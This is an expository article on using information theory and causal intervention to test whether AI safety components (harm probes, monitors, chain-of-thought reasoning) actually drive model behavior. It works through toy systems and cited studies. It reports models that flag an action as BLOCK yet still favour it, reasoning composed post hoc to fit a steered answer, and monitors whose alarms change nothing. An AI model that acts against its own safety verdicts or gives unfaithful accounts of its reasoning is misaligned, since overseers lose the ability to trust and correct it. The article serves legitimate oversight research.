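# Information-theoretic tests of whether safety components drive model behavior

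## Safety components, idle components and the basic measures

Artificial intelligence developers rely on parts of their systems, called safety components, to keep the systems' behavior safe. One such component is the internal representation of harm that a language model, a program that generates text in response to a prompt, may form while it processes a request. Another is a monitor, often a second model, that may check what the first one is about to do. A third is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write before they answer or act, which people or other programs can search for signs of trouble.

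A safety component can pass inspection and still have no effect on the model's output. It is idle if its state could change without changing that output. Information theory, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, provides several tests for idleness. These tests measure different things, and it is easy to choose the wrong one.

The matter is pressing because arguments that AI systems are safe now rely on monitors and visible reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint statement by some forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) described readable reasoning as a unique opportunity, because an automated monitor can flag an intention to misbehave before the model acts on it. They also called the opportunity fragile. Training that rewards only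 final results may let the reasoning drift away from readable English, training that grades the reasoning may make it a less faithful record, and new architectures may not need written reasoning at all. They asked for evaluations including measures of causal relevance, such as altering a chain of thought and checking whether the output changes. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) considers how such monitoring could support a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Among other things, this would require a way, still missing, to establish which dangerous things a model can do without written reasoning. According to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), that ability had grown enough by October 2026 to cast doubt on the future of the approach.

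### Three cases

In a study of medical triage, a model represented harm that it often failed to act on. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested the open model Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 short patient cases, 144 of which physicians had labeled hazardous. The model's replies flagged 65 of the 144. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that detects a concept in a model's internal activations. Its AUROC was 0.982, meaning that it scores a randomly chosen hazardous case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 98% of the time.

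Basu and colleagues subtract the 45% detection rate from the probe's 98% AUROC and report a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and behavior. But the two figures are on different scales, because a detection rate depends on how readily the model raises an alarm and AUROC does not. The mix of cases may also have inflated the probe's score. Physicians had written 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages, so a probe that had learned only to tell physician-written cases from real messages would score about 0.83. The size of the gap is therefore doubtful, but it is much more plausible that the activations held some usable sign of hazard in cases the model missed.

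Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Act on What You See*, found something similar in a model that turns camera images into robot movements. Their probe detected an approaching near-collision with about 74% accuracy, even at the layer that feeds the part of the model that chooses movements. Yet the model's planned paths left an average clearance of only 0.3 meters on the dangerous frames. After the researchers retrained the model to respond to future risk, the average on those frames rose to 1.25 meters, so there had been room to steer farther away. They call the original danger signal "unused, not absent". *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about language models that answer from retrieved documents, but its evidence is weak because the best probe was right only 64.5% of the time.

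A monitor is idle when its alarm changes nothing. A simple example is a classifier that writes "unsafe" to a log file nobody reads. A less obvious case can occur inside a single model, where the model's own verdict is the alarm. *Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models in a simulated workspace. Each model was asked about the same proposed action twice, once for a verdict (ALLOW or BLOCK) and once for a choice among possible next actions. In 60 test scenarios, the workspace's rules forbade the action but nothing technical prevented it. Qwen3-32B returned BLOCK but still gave the forbidden action a higher probability than the alternatives in 16 of the 60 scenarios, Mistral Small did so in 35, and Gemma 3 27B did so in all 60. Giving an action a higher probability is weaker than carrying it out.

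Chen and colleagues then pushed the models' activations in the direction of BLOCK. In Gemma, this moved the verdict score by 18.7 but the later action score by less than 0.0001, while a push aimed at the action itself moved the action score by 0.21. Supplying a BLOCK verdict as text in the prompt shifted preferences strongly in all three models, so a written verdict had a strong effect even though the internal state that produces the model's own verdict had almost none. Ordinary software can also connect a verdict to an action. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, a guardrail model examines each proposed action. If the verdict is "unsafe", the system does not execute the action and asks the agent for a revised one, so the guardrail affects behavior even when its verdict is wrong.

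A model's written reasoning may also be post-hoc, meaning that the model composes it to fit an answer it has already settled on. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes on the activations of five small models immediately before the reasoning began. On three of four yes-or-no tasks, the probes predicted the eventual answer well, with an AUROC above 0.9 in 14 of 15 pairings of model and task. On the fourth, logical deduction, the AUROC was 0.69 to 0.88, which makes sense if the models work out such answers as they write. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) likewise found that the final answer is readable early on easy questions and less so on hard ones. Cox and colleagues also pushed the activations toward the wrong answer while the models were writing their reasoning. One model, asked whether a sentence about sports was plausible, supported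 its new answer with the premise that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player".

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, got a similar result for actions. A probe applied before the first word of reasoning could predict whether a model would call an external tool, with an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. Pushing the model along the probe's direction at full strength flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether the push was toward or away from a tool call. For example, one model normally replied that it could not play the song "Baby Shark" when it had only a volume control. Under the push, its reasoning concluded that it could play the song by setting the volume to 100.

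Reasoning can still affect a model's answer even when the answer appears early. When Cox and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 pairings of model and task. Replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers in every model on one task, spotting anachronisms. On that task, the models could do without the reasoning text but still followed it when it was wrong, so whether a component counts as idle can depend on how one changes it.

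### Four questions

Findings like these are easy to misread because they involve four separate questions: whether the information is present in the component, whether a given reader can extract it, whether the model uses it, and whether the behavior would change without it.

Whether information is present in a component depends only on the component's statistical relation to something else, such as the hazard label, but extracting that information also depends on the reader. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, compare an ideal monitor, which knows exactly how the model turns reasoning into output, with practical monitors that don't. Reasoning in a private code could contain everything the ideal monitor needs and still be useless to a human reader. *Monitorability Is Trainable* adds that a monitor may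 predict wrongly even when the relevant fact is stated in plain words.

Extracting a signal with a probe is little evidence that the model uses it. Researchers attach the probe from outside, and the model's later layers need not respond to the signal it picks up. Chen and colleagues call this the difference between "information availability and causal authority".

A component can be used without being needed. Suppose two monitors watch the same action, either can stop it, and both raise the alarm. Each has a working connection to the outcome, but if an engineer removes one, the other still stops the action. A test that removes one component at a time would therefore wrongly classify both as idle.

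### The causal graph

A causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow means direct influence, helps to distinguish the questions. Let X be the prompt, S the state of a safety component, Z the chain of thought, O the output, and Y a property of the output such as "unsafe". Anwar and colleagues draw arrows from X to Z, from both X and Z to O, and from both X and O to Y. The prompt has an arrow to Y because the same output can be harmless after one request and unsafe after another. For an internal representation or a monitor, S replaces Z. A monitor that inspects a proposed action, like the one in OSGuard, fits the graph if X includes the proposal and O is the action the system finally takes.

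The prompt can therefore influence the output by two routes, one through the component and one directly from X to O, called the bypass. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) gives the example of a misleading hint in the prompt. The answer changes to match the hint, while the reasoning stays almost the same and never mentions it. Most systems consult the question while producing the answer, so a bypass is not in itself a fault. The component is idle when all of the prompt's influence on the output goes through the bypass and S or Z has no effect on O.

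For written reasoning, the design of current models limits the bypass. Korbak and colleagues explain that nearly all leading models are Transformers, in which information moves up through a fixed stack of layers and can return from later layers to earlier ones only through the generated text. A sufficiently long series of dependent steps must therefore pass through Z. Shorter computations can avoid Z, as can any part of a long one that fits within the stack.

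### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

The basic measures go back to 1948, when Claude Shannon proposed measuring information with logarithms in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. An event with probability p carries log(1/p) units of information, so rarer events carry more. With base 2 logarithms the unit is the bit, a word Shannon credits to J. W. Tukey. With natural logarithms it is the nat, which Shannon called a natural unit. One bit is about 0.693 nats. The base changes only the scale, but readers comparing results from two papers have to check it.

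Entropy is the average information in a variable, or equally the uncertainty about it before one looks:

H(O) = Σ p(o) log(1/p(o))

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.469 bits, because its result is easier to predict.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. Scarlett (2025), in *CS5275 Lecture 8*, defines it as a difference of entropies:

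I(S;O) = H(O) − H(O|S)

Here H(O|S) is the average uncertainty about O that remains once S is known. The same formula works for S and Y. If half of all outputs are unsafe and a monitor correctly classifies 90% of safe outputs and 90% of unsafe ones, the mutual information between its alarm and the true label is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Mutual information can never exceed the entropy of either variable, which matters in safety work because unsafe outputs are usually rare. If only 1% of outputs are unsafe, the label's entropy is 0.081 bits, so even a perfect monitor scores only 0.081 bits, and a low value doesn't necessarily mean the monitor is poor.

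Conditional mutual information is what remains between two variables when a third is already known:

I(S;O|X) = H(O|X) − H(O|X,S)

If X and S are two fair coin tosses and O records whether they match, S alone provides no information about O, so I(S;O) = 0. Once X is known, S determines O, so I(S;O|X) = 1 bit. In the causal graph, the prompt X influences both the component S and the output O. Conditioning on X removes any dependence between S and O that arises only from this shared influence.

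Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes, for example a model's outputs with a component in place and with the component removed:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(o) log(P(o)/Q(o))

KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it depends on their order. The divergence from the 90% coin to the fair coin is 0.531 bits, and in the other direction it is 0.737 bits, so a reported value means little unless the reader knows which distribution came first. Mutual information is the KL divergence from the actual joint distribution of two variables to the one they would have if they were independent.

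### Intervention

An observer can compute every one of these quantities from records of a system that runs undisturbed. An intervention, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation writes as do(S = s), sets S from outside and so cuts the arrow from X to S. Provided that X is the only common influence on S and O, the two situations give different formulas:

observing: P(o | S = s) = Σ P(x | s) P(o | x, s)

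intervening: P(o | do(S = s)) = Σ P(x) P(o | x, s)

Both sums run over all prompts x. Observing that S has the value s gives evidence about the prompt, so the first formula weights each prompt by P(x | s). Setting S to s by hand gives no such evidence, so the second formula weights each prompt by P(x).

A component can share information with the output without affecting it. For example, let X be a fair coin toss, and let component S and output O each copy X, with O ignoring S. S and O always match, so they share a full bit of information, but S is idle. If we set S to heads by hand, O still shows heads only half the time. No number of records would reveal this, because S and X always match in them, so we can't see what O would do if S and X differed. Jia and colleagues similarly argue that transcripts alone cannot establish that a model needs its chain of thought, and that someone has to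 change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

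## Why shared information does not prove influence

An idle component can match the output perfectly, as the coin-toss example showed. Four small systems show which observational measures fail, why, and when an analyst can trust them. In each system, half of the prompts are harmful (X = 1) and half are harmless (X = 0). S is a harm detector that equals 1 when it registers harm. O = 1 means that the model refuses, except in the combined system.

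### Four small systems

In the driving system, S copies X and O copies S, so the detector alone determines whether the model refuses. In the idle system, as in the coin-toss example, S and O both copy X, and S has no effect on O.

In both systems, X, S and O are all 1 for half of the prompts and all 0 for the rest, so the records are identical. Knowing S removes the full bit of uncertainty about O, so I(S;O) = 1 bit in both. Conditioning on the prompt does not distinguish the systems either. X already determines O, so S adds no information and I(S;O|X) = 0 in both.

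Other mechanisms fit these records too. Suppose, following an example in Ay and Polani's *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (2006), that O copies S whenever S and X agree and is a coin toss whenever they disagree. Since S and X never disagree, the coin toss never happens and does not show up in the records. The problem extends beyond toy examples. Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that for almost all causal models, observational data do not determine what interventions would do, as *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) recounts.

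The combined system is a forced-choice test. The model must answer A or B, where one letter means refusing and the other means complying. The tester shuffles which letter means which so that a preference for one letter cannot bias the result. Let K = 0 when B means refusal and K = 1 when A does, and let O be the chosen letter, with 0 for A and 1 for B. A model that refuses exactly when S = 1 then follows the rule O = S xor K, where xor ("exclusive or") gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1.

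As in the earlier example of two matched coin tosses, I(S;O) = 0, but conditioning on the option order K gives I(S;O|K) = 1 bit. Someone who tabulated the letters without the order would conclude that the detector was irrelevant, although it determines every answer. Recording "refused" or "complied" instead of the letter would prevent this mistake. It is much harder to prevent when the second input is an unlabeled activation inside a network, because the analyst doesn't know what to condition on.

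In the backup system, two detectors S₁ and S₂ both copy X, and the model refuses if either is 1. Each detector shares 1 bit with the output, but I(S₁;O|S₂) = 0 because S₂ already provides all the information in S₁. An analyst who looked only at X, S₁ and O would find the same records as in the driving and idle systems.

It is tempting to read I(S;O|X) as what remains of the shared information after subtracting the prompt's contribution. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, explain why this is wrong with the help of a scheme called partial information decomposition. It splits the information that S and X together provide about O into a part unique to S, a part unique to X, a redundant part that either one provides alone, and a synergistic part that only the pair provides. The two measures then contain different parts:

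I(S;O) = unique to S + redundant

I(S;O|X) = unique to S + synergistic

Conditioning therefore removes redundant information but adds synergistic information. In the driving, idle and backup systems, the whole bit is redundant, so conditioning removes it. In the combined system, with K in place of X, the whole bit is synergistic, so it appears only after conditioning. James and colleagues noted that there was no broadly accepted way to compute the unique part, which seems the natural thing to measure. Even an agreed formula would not distinguish the driving system from the idle one, because their records are identical.

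### A detector that makes mistakes

Errors make the systems easier to tell apart. Suppose that S misreads 10% of prompts at random, and that nothing else in the system influences or shares these errors. In the backup system, both detectors make such errors independently of each other. The values in bits become:

| System | I(S;O), perfect S | I(S;O given X), perfect S | I(S;O), 10% errors | I(S;O given X), 10% errors |
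|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Idle | 1 | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Combined | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup (one detector) | 1 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

In the driving system, O still copies S, so they share a full bit. Someone who knows the prompt X is still unsure whether S has misread it. That uncertainty is 0.469 bits, the same as for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Because O copies S, learning S removes the same uncertainty about O, so I(S;O|X) is 0.469 bits. In the idle system, X still determines O completely, so S adds no information about O and I(S;O|X) is zero.

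Only the records of misread prompts distinguish the two systems. When a prompt is harmful but S = 0, the driving system complies and the idle system refuses. The earlier formula for do(S = s) also requires these records, because it needs P(o | x, s) for all four combinations of prompt and component state, and two of them never occur when the detector is perfect. An imperfect detector supplies the missing combinations, so an analyst can compute the effect of setting S without intervening on the system.

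The combined system still scores zero because the shuffled letters hide the detector's effect. Conditioning on both X and K raises the value to 0.47 bits, as in the driving system. In the backup system, the score averages 0.16 bits but differs greatly between the two kinds of prompt. It is 0.28 bits on harmless prompts, where a single false alarm always causes a refusal. A developer would install a backup for the harmful prompts, but the score there is only 0.03 bits because the second detector usually catches what the first one misses.

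I(S;O|X) cannot exceed H(S|X), the variation left in S once the prompt is fixed. For a detector that misreads only 1% of prompts, it is at most 0.08 bits, even if the detector determines every refusal. The more accurate a detector is, the less passive records can show about its influence. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) proved a general version of this in *Quantifying Causal Influences*. As long as no hidden variable affects both S and O, conditional mutual information is never larger than their measure of causal strength. It equals that measure when S and X are independent, and falls far below it when S nearly copies X. Under that condition on hidden variables, a positive value is good evidence of influence, but a zero may mean only that S never varied for any given prompt.

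This limit is severe for internal representations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes the activations at each layer of a network as a function of the layer before, beginning with the input. If X is the full text of the prompt, it therefore determines every activation the network computes while reading it. H(S|X) and I(S;O|X) are then both zero, whether the representation S controls refusal or does nothing. Written reasoning is easier to study in this respect, because a model that picks its words with some randomness can produce different chains of thought for the same prompt.

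### Hidden common causes

An analyst can avoid the zero by conditioning on less than the full text, for example only on the label "harmful" or "harmless". S then varies among prompts with the same label. But the rest of the prompt is no longer held fixed, and some of it may affect both S and O.

Suppose that 10% of prompts have a feature E, misleading wording such as a violent idiom in a harmless question or a friendly tone in a harmful one. E flips the detector's reading and, by a separate route, also flips the model's decision to refuse. S still has no effect on O, but the two now always agree, and both differ from X in 10% of cases, so I(S;O) = 1 bit and I(S;O|X) = 0.47 bits. The driving system with a 10% error rate has the same joint distribution of X, S and O, and therefore the same values. The test that seemed to expose idle detectors thus fails to detect this one.

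Recording E would not show whether the output depends on S. X and E together determine S, so the mutual information between S and the output, conditional on X and E, is zero whether or not the output depends on S. Conditioning on everything would give zero for every component, while conditioning on too little can make an idle component look active.

Joshi and colleagues make the same point about refusal in language models. If some activations predict whether a model will refuse, an earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. The prediction is evidence that refusal is "decodable from this layer", but not that the layer computes it. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) extends the warning to models that reason in their activations instead of in text, because claims about how that reasoning works often rest on what can be decoded from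 the activations.

In a trained model, a component can even suppress the behavior it predicts. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examined small models that had learned to process sequences of brackets. Models whose attention followed the nesting of the brackets tended to apply a nesting rule to unfamiliar sequences. But blocking this attention pattern could make models follow the rule more closely, so the pattern had been suppressing the rule. Mutual information cannot reveal this because it has no sign. A detector that makes refusal less likely can share as much information with the output as one that makes refusal more likely.

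Passive records are sufficient when they satisfy Pearl's back-door criterion, which requires a set of recorded variables that S does not influence and that block every path between S and O beginning with an arrow into S. Raginsky (2011), in *Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus*, restated the blocking requirement as zero KL divergence, given the recorded variables, between the distribution of O after observing S and its distribution after setting S. In the noisy driving and idle systems, X alone satisfies the criterion. With the misleading wording it does not, and the records of X, S and O would not reveal this. S must also still vary once the recorded variables are fixed. A separate monitor with random errors could meet both conditions, but an activation inside the model it is supposed to control usually can't, at least when the analyst has only records.

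### Agents that act over many steps

Mutual information is also symmetric, meaning I(S;O) = I(O;S), so it gives the same score to a monitor that steers an agent as to one that only records what the agent did. Raginsky quotes the information theorist James Massey: "statistical dependence, unlike causality, has no inherent directivity."

For agents that take many actions in sequence, the order of events supplies a direction. Let Sₜ be the monitor's state at step t and Oₜ the agent's action. Transfer entropy, which Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, measures how much the monitor's past helps to predict the agent's next action beyond what the agent's own past already reveals:

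T(S→O) = I(past of S; Oₜ | past of O)

Directed information, which Massey defined in 1990, adds up similar terms over a whole run of n steps:

I(Sⁿ→Oⁿ) = Σ I(Sⁱ; Oᵢ | Oⁱ⁻¹)

The sum runs over i from 1 to n, and Sⁱ stands for all the monitor's states up to and including step i. *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) explains that each term equals the transfer entropy at that step plus any information S and O share within the step. Directed information therefore also covers a monitor that reacts before the agent's action goes through.

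Both measures correctly attribute no influence to a monitor that only keeps a log. If the agent's actions are ten independent coin tosses and the monitor repeats each one a step later, the two sequences share 9 bits of information. The directed information is 9 bits from agent to monitor and zero from monitor to agent.

Researchers have begun to apply these measures to language models. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) proposes directed information as the basic quantity for describing how a model generates text. *CASPIAN* (2026) uses a form of transfer entropy to trace attacks that spread among cooperating agents through messages and tool calls. It uses the term "causal influence", but defines it as predictive dependence given the history. Such dependence may be enough to raise an alarm, but it does not establish that one agent changed what another did.

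Ay and Polani found a case in which transfer entropy fails to detect influence. Two processes copy each other's previous value, so that Oₜ = Sₜ₋₁ and Sₜ = Oₜ₋₁. They start with opposite values, 0 and 1 or 1 and 0 with equal chance, and then swap values at every step. Each process depends entirely on the other. But O alternates between 0 and 1, so its own past already predicts its next value with certainty, and the past of S adds nothing. The same is true for S, so transfer entropy is zero in both directions.

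Janzing and colleagues point out that directed information also fails, because it conditions on the same past. Its full form gives 1 bit at the first step, but that bit comes from the opposite starting values, not from any influence. Every later term is zero, so the average per step approaches zero as the run gets longer.

Two processes that never interact would produce the same records if each one inverted its own previous value. Janzing and colleagues concede that the example is "somewhat unfair" because no observational measure could tell the two cases apart. They then made the copying slightly unreliable, so that who copies whom can be inferred from the records. When each copy is wrong 10% of the time, Sₜ₋₁ and Oₜ share 0.53 bits, all of it due to copying, while transfer entropy is 0.21 bits. With 1% errors, the shared information rises to 0.92 bits and transfer entropy falls to 0.06.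 So transfer entropy can shrink as influence grows, even when the records contain enough evidence to detect the influence.

The xor problem also arises with transfer entropy. James and colleagues consider a process in which each value is the xor of the previous values of two independent coin-toss sequences. Transfer entropy from either sequence alone is zero, but it is 1 bit when conditioned on the other sequence. They object to crediting that bit to one source, since neither provides it alone. But 1 bit is a reasonable answer when judging whether a component is idle, because flipping either input would always flip the result.

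Transfer entropy can change considerably with how much history the analyst includes. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, tested this on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1 and update together by a fixed rule based on their own state and those of their two neighbors. The effect of a cell on its right-hand neighbor was 0.523 bits by an interventional measure. Transfer entropy with 16 steps of the receiving cell's history was 0.080 bits, or 0.193 when they also conditioned on the receiving cell's other neighbor. Much of the automaton settles into repeating patterns, where a long history makes each cell predictable even though its neighbors still affect it. When they kept the conditioning on the other neighbor but cut the history to the single step used in the rule, transfer entropy was 0.521 bits, almost the same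 as the interventional measure.

That agreement required knowing the direct causes of each cell in advance and having records in which those causes varied enough. Lizier and Prokopenko give the example of a short circuit that starts a fire only when something flammable is nearby. If nobody observes the short circuit near something flammable with no other source of fire present, transfer entropy cannot connect it to the fire. The same difficulty affects an emergency monitor that stops an agent only when the agent attempts something dangerous. If the logs contain no such attempt, transfer entropy from the monitor to the agent is zero, whether or not the monitor would have worked.

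## Information measures that use intervention

Several information measures use experiments that set a component's state directly, so the experimenter does not have to wait for the right cases to appear in the logs. These measures all give zero for a detector that the model ignores, but they give different values for backups, rare alarms and components that act only in combination with something else.

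### Information flow

Ay and Polani proposed a measure called information flow, which is in effect the mutual information between S and O in an experiment that sets S at random. They compare it to tracing a river with dye. The dye is a substance that the river does not normally contain, so wherever it turns up, the water must have carried it there. A randomly set S plays the same part, because it has no connection to the prompt. The experimenter gives S each value s as often as it normally occurs, and the formula is:

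I(S→O) = Σ P(s) P(o | do(s)) log( P(o | do(s)) / P*(o) )

The sum runs over all values s and o, and do(s) is short for do(S = s). P*(o) = Σ P(s′) P(o | do(s′)) is the overall frequency of the output o in the experiment. Replacing do(s) with s throughout gives ordinary mutual information.

In the driving system, setting S to 1 always produces a refusal and setting it to 0 never does, so the information flow is 1 bit. In the idle system, the model refuses half the time whatever value the experimenter gives S, so the information flow is 0 bits. In the variant where O copies S when S and X agree and is a coin toss when they disagree, the information flow is 0.19 bits. All three systems had identical records.

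In the backup system, setting S₁ to 1 always produces a refusal. Setting it to 0 makes the output depend on S₂, which triggers a refusal on half of the prompts. The model therefore refuses in three quarters of all trials, which gives O an entropy of 0.81 bits. Given the value of S₁, the remaining uncertainty about O is 0 bits in half of the trials and 1 bit in the other half, or 0.5 bits on average. The difference, 0.31 bits, is the information flow from one detector.

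In the combined system the result is 0, because the shuffled option order K makes the two letters equally likely whatever the value of S. To deal with such cases, Ay and Polani let the experimenter also set other variables by intervention, which they call "imposing" them. With K imposed, S determines the letter, and I(S→O | do(K)) = 1 bit. Information flow covers every route from S to O if the experimenter imposes nothing, and only the direct route if the experimenter imposes all other variables. Lizier and Prokopenko add that isolating the direct route only requires imposing variables that block all the indirect ones.

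Information flow also works in several cases where the observational measures failed. It is 1 bit for the two processes that copy each other's previous value and 0 for the two that only invert their own. It is also 0 when misleading wording flips both an idle detector and the model's decision, although the mutual information was 1 bit. In the driving system, it remains 1 bit when the detector misreads 10% or 1% of prompts, so a detector's accuracy no longer hides its influence.

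A positive information flow proves that a causal route leads from S to O, but a flow of zero does not rule one out, as the combined system shows.

### Causal strength

Janzing and colleagues began from the other end. They wrote down five postulates for the strength of an arrow in a causal graph and then looked for a measure that satisfies them:

- Deleting arrows of zero strength leaves a graph that is still compatible with the observed distribution.
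- If the whole graph is S → O, the strength of the arrow is the mutual information I(S;O).
- The strength of S → O depends only on how O responds to its direct causes and on how often each combination of those causes occurs.
- The strength is at least as large as the conditional mutual information between S and O given O's other direct causes.
- If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every smaller set within it.

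They do not insist that every reasonable measure must obey these rules. Their own measure treats an arrow as a wire. Someone cuts the wire from S to O and feeds the loose end with an independent copy of S, which takes each value as often as S does but has no relation to the prompt. In practice, this amounts to shuffling the detector's readings among the prompts. The model receives the usual number of alarms, but on the wrong prompts. Causal strength is the KL divergence from the original joint distribution to the one after the cut:

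C(S→O) = D(P ‖ P_cut) = Σ P(x, s, o) log( P(o | x, s) / Σ P(s′) P(o | x, s′) )

Here X stands for all of O's other direct causes, and the inner sum runs over the values s′ of the independent copy.

In the driving system, S determines the original output. After the cut, each output has probability 1/2 whatever the prompt, so the strength is log(1/(1/2)) = 1 bit. In the idle system, the cut changes nothing, so the strength is 0. In the combined system, S and K together determine O, but after the cut each letter has probability 1/2 even when K is known, so the strength is again 1 bit. In the backup system, cutting the wire from S₁ makes no difference on harmful prompts, because S₂ still triggers the refusal. On harmless prompts, the original model never refuses, but after the cut it refuses half the time, which contributes log 2 = 1 bit. Averaged over the two kinds of prompt, the strength is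 0.5 bits.

| System | Information flow, nothing imposed | Information flow, other input imposed | Causal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Combined | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Backup (one detector) | 0.31 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The "other input" in the table is X for the driving and idle systems, K for the combined system and S₂ for the backup system.

The strengths of separate arrows do not sum to their joint strength. If someone cuts both wires in the backup system and feeds each with its own independent copy, the model refuses three quarters of all prompts at random. The joint strength is then 1.21 bits, which is more than the sum of the separate strengths (0.5 bits each) and more than the output's entropy (1 bit). The output's entropy does not limit a KL divergence, because the divergence measures how badly the scrambled system would predict the original one.

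Causal strength can also miss the influence of redundant components. Janzing and colleagues describe a code that sends several copies of one bit and decodes them by majority vote. Three accurate monitors that decide by majority have the same structure. Cutting one arrow replaces its input with a random one, but the other two monitors outvote it, so each arrow has a strength of zero. Cutting all three makes the decision random, and their joint strength is 1 bit. The last postulate permits this because it rules out only the reverse case, in which a set of arrows has zero strength but contains an arrow of positive strength. Computing causal strength one arrow at a time therefore has the same weakness as testing monitors by removing one at a time.

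Cutting an arrow also differs from setting the variable at its tail. A monitor may send its verdict both to a log and to the mechanism that stops an agent. Setting the monitor's state changes both, while cutting only the arrow to the stopping mechanism leaves the log intact. An analyst can thus use causal strength to find which of a component's arrows matters, but has to cut every arrow leaving the component to measure its whole effect.

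### What to impose, and what intervention disturbs

Janzing and colleagues object that information flow depends on an arbitrary choice of what to impose. The table supports this objection, because two such choices each give a value of zero for a working detector. If the analyst imposes nothing, information flow is zero for the detector in the combined system. If the analyst always imposes the other input, it is zero for the driving detector, because a perfect detector has only one possible reading once the prompt is fixed.

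Sometimes information flow is 0 whatever the analyst chooses to impose, even though the output depends on the component. Suppose O is a tamper alarm that sounds when the detector's reading S differs from the true label X, so O = S xor X. As long as the detector is perfect, the alarm stays silent. If the analyst sets S and imposes nothing else, the alarm sounds on half of the prompts for either value of S, so the information flow is 0. If the analyst imposes X, S cannot vary, and the flow is again 0. But cutting the link from S to O makes the alarm sound half the time, and the causal strength is 1 bit. Janzing and colleagues use the same xor arrangement and point out that, without the link from S, there would be no explanation for why the output is the same for both values of X.

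They also object that imposing X gives different results depending on whether X influences S or S influences X, even when the joint distribution is the same. This violates their third postulate. The objection seems weaker, because an analyst who asks about a component's total effect may have good reason to care what is upstream and downstream. For the narrower question of whether a particular connection has any effect, causal strength is safer because it doesn't require deciding what to impose.

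The measure requires knowledge of how the output would respond to combinations that never occur. In the backup system, the 0.5 bits come entirely from harmless prompts on which S₁ gives a false alarm, which never happens with a perfect detector. Janzing and colleagues assume these responses are known, but for a component inside an AI system, someone has to find them by experiment.

Ay, who co-invented information flow, wrote in *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) that interventions disturb the system, and that it is unclear how far the result describes the information flows in the undisturbed system. Information flow also lacks the chain rule of ordinary mutual information, under which the contributions of several inputs add up to the total.

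Ay's alternative keeps the natural distribution and changes what one conditions on. It groups together any values of an input that the mechanism producing O cannot tell apart, whatever the other inputs are, and then conditions on the group instead of the exact value. In the driving system, O ignores X, so both values of X fall into one group and carry no information. The parts then add up:

I(X→O) + I(S→O | X) = I(X,S;O)

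The terms are 0 + 1 = 1 bit for the driving system and 1 + 0 = 1 bit for the idle system, so the new measure distinguishes the two without disturbing either. Because their records are identical, the measure must also depend on the rule by which O responds to its inputs. Unless the analyst can read this rule from the system's code, finding it still requires an intervention. In the backup system, the measure assigns the whole bit to whichever detector comes first in the sum and nothing to the other.

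Ay's objection is strong when the question is how a system normally processes information. It is weaker here, because whether a component is idle is a question about how the system behaves when disturbed.

### Direct and indirect effects

The measures so far start from the component. One can also start from the prompt and measure how much of its influence passes through the component and how much bypasses it. Statisticians call this mediation analysis, with the component as the mediator. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Schamberg, Xie and colleagues, 2020) translates Pearl's definitions of its main concepts into information measures.

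Their total effect compares the output under one particular prompt x with the output under a randomly drawn prompt:

total effect of x = D( P(O | do(x)) ‖ Σ P(x′) P(O | do(x′)) )

The direct and indirect effects start from the same distribution, P(O | do(x)), but each randomizes only one route. For the natural direct effect, the bypass receives a randomly drawn prompt while the component keeps the state it has under x. For the natural indirect effect, the component takes the state it would have under a random prompt while the bypass still receives x. If randomizing a route leaves the output distribution unchanged, the effect along that route is zero.

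The total effect of a harmful prompt is 1 bit in both the driving system and the idle system. In the driving system, the direct effect is 0 and the indirect effect is 1 bit, while the reverse is true in the idle system. Mediation experiments on language models try to draw this distinction for written reasoning, with Z in place of S.

In the backup system, S₁ is the mediator and S₂ is part of the bypass. For a harmless prompt, the total, direct and indirect effects are all 1 bit, because a false alarm on either route is enough to cause a refusal. For a harmful prompt, the total effect is 1 bit but the direct and indirect effects are both 0, because either detector can trigger the refusal alone. The direct and indirect effects therefore need not add up to the total effect, and both can be 0 on harmful prompts, where the safeguard matters most, even though both detectors work.

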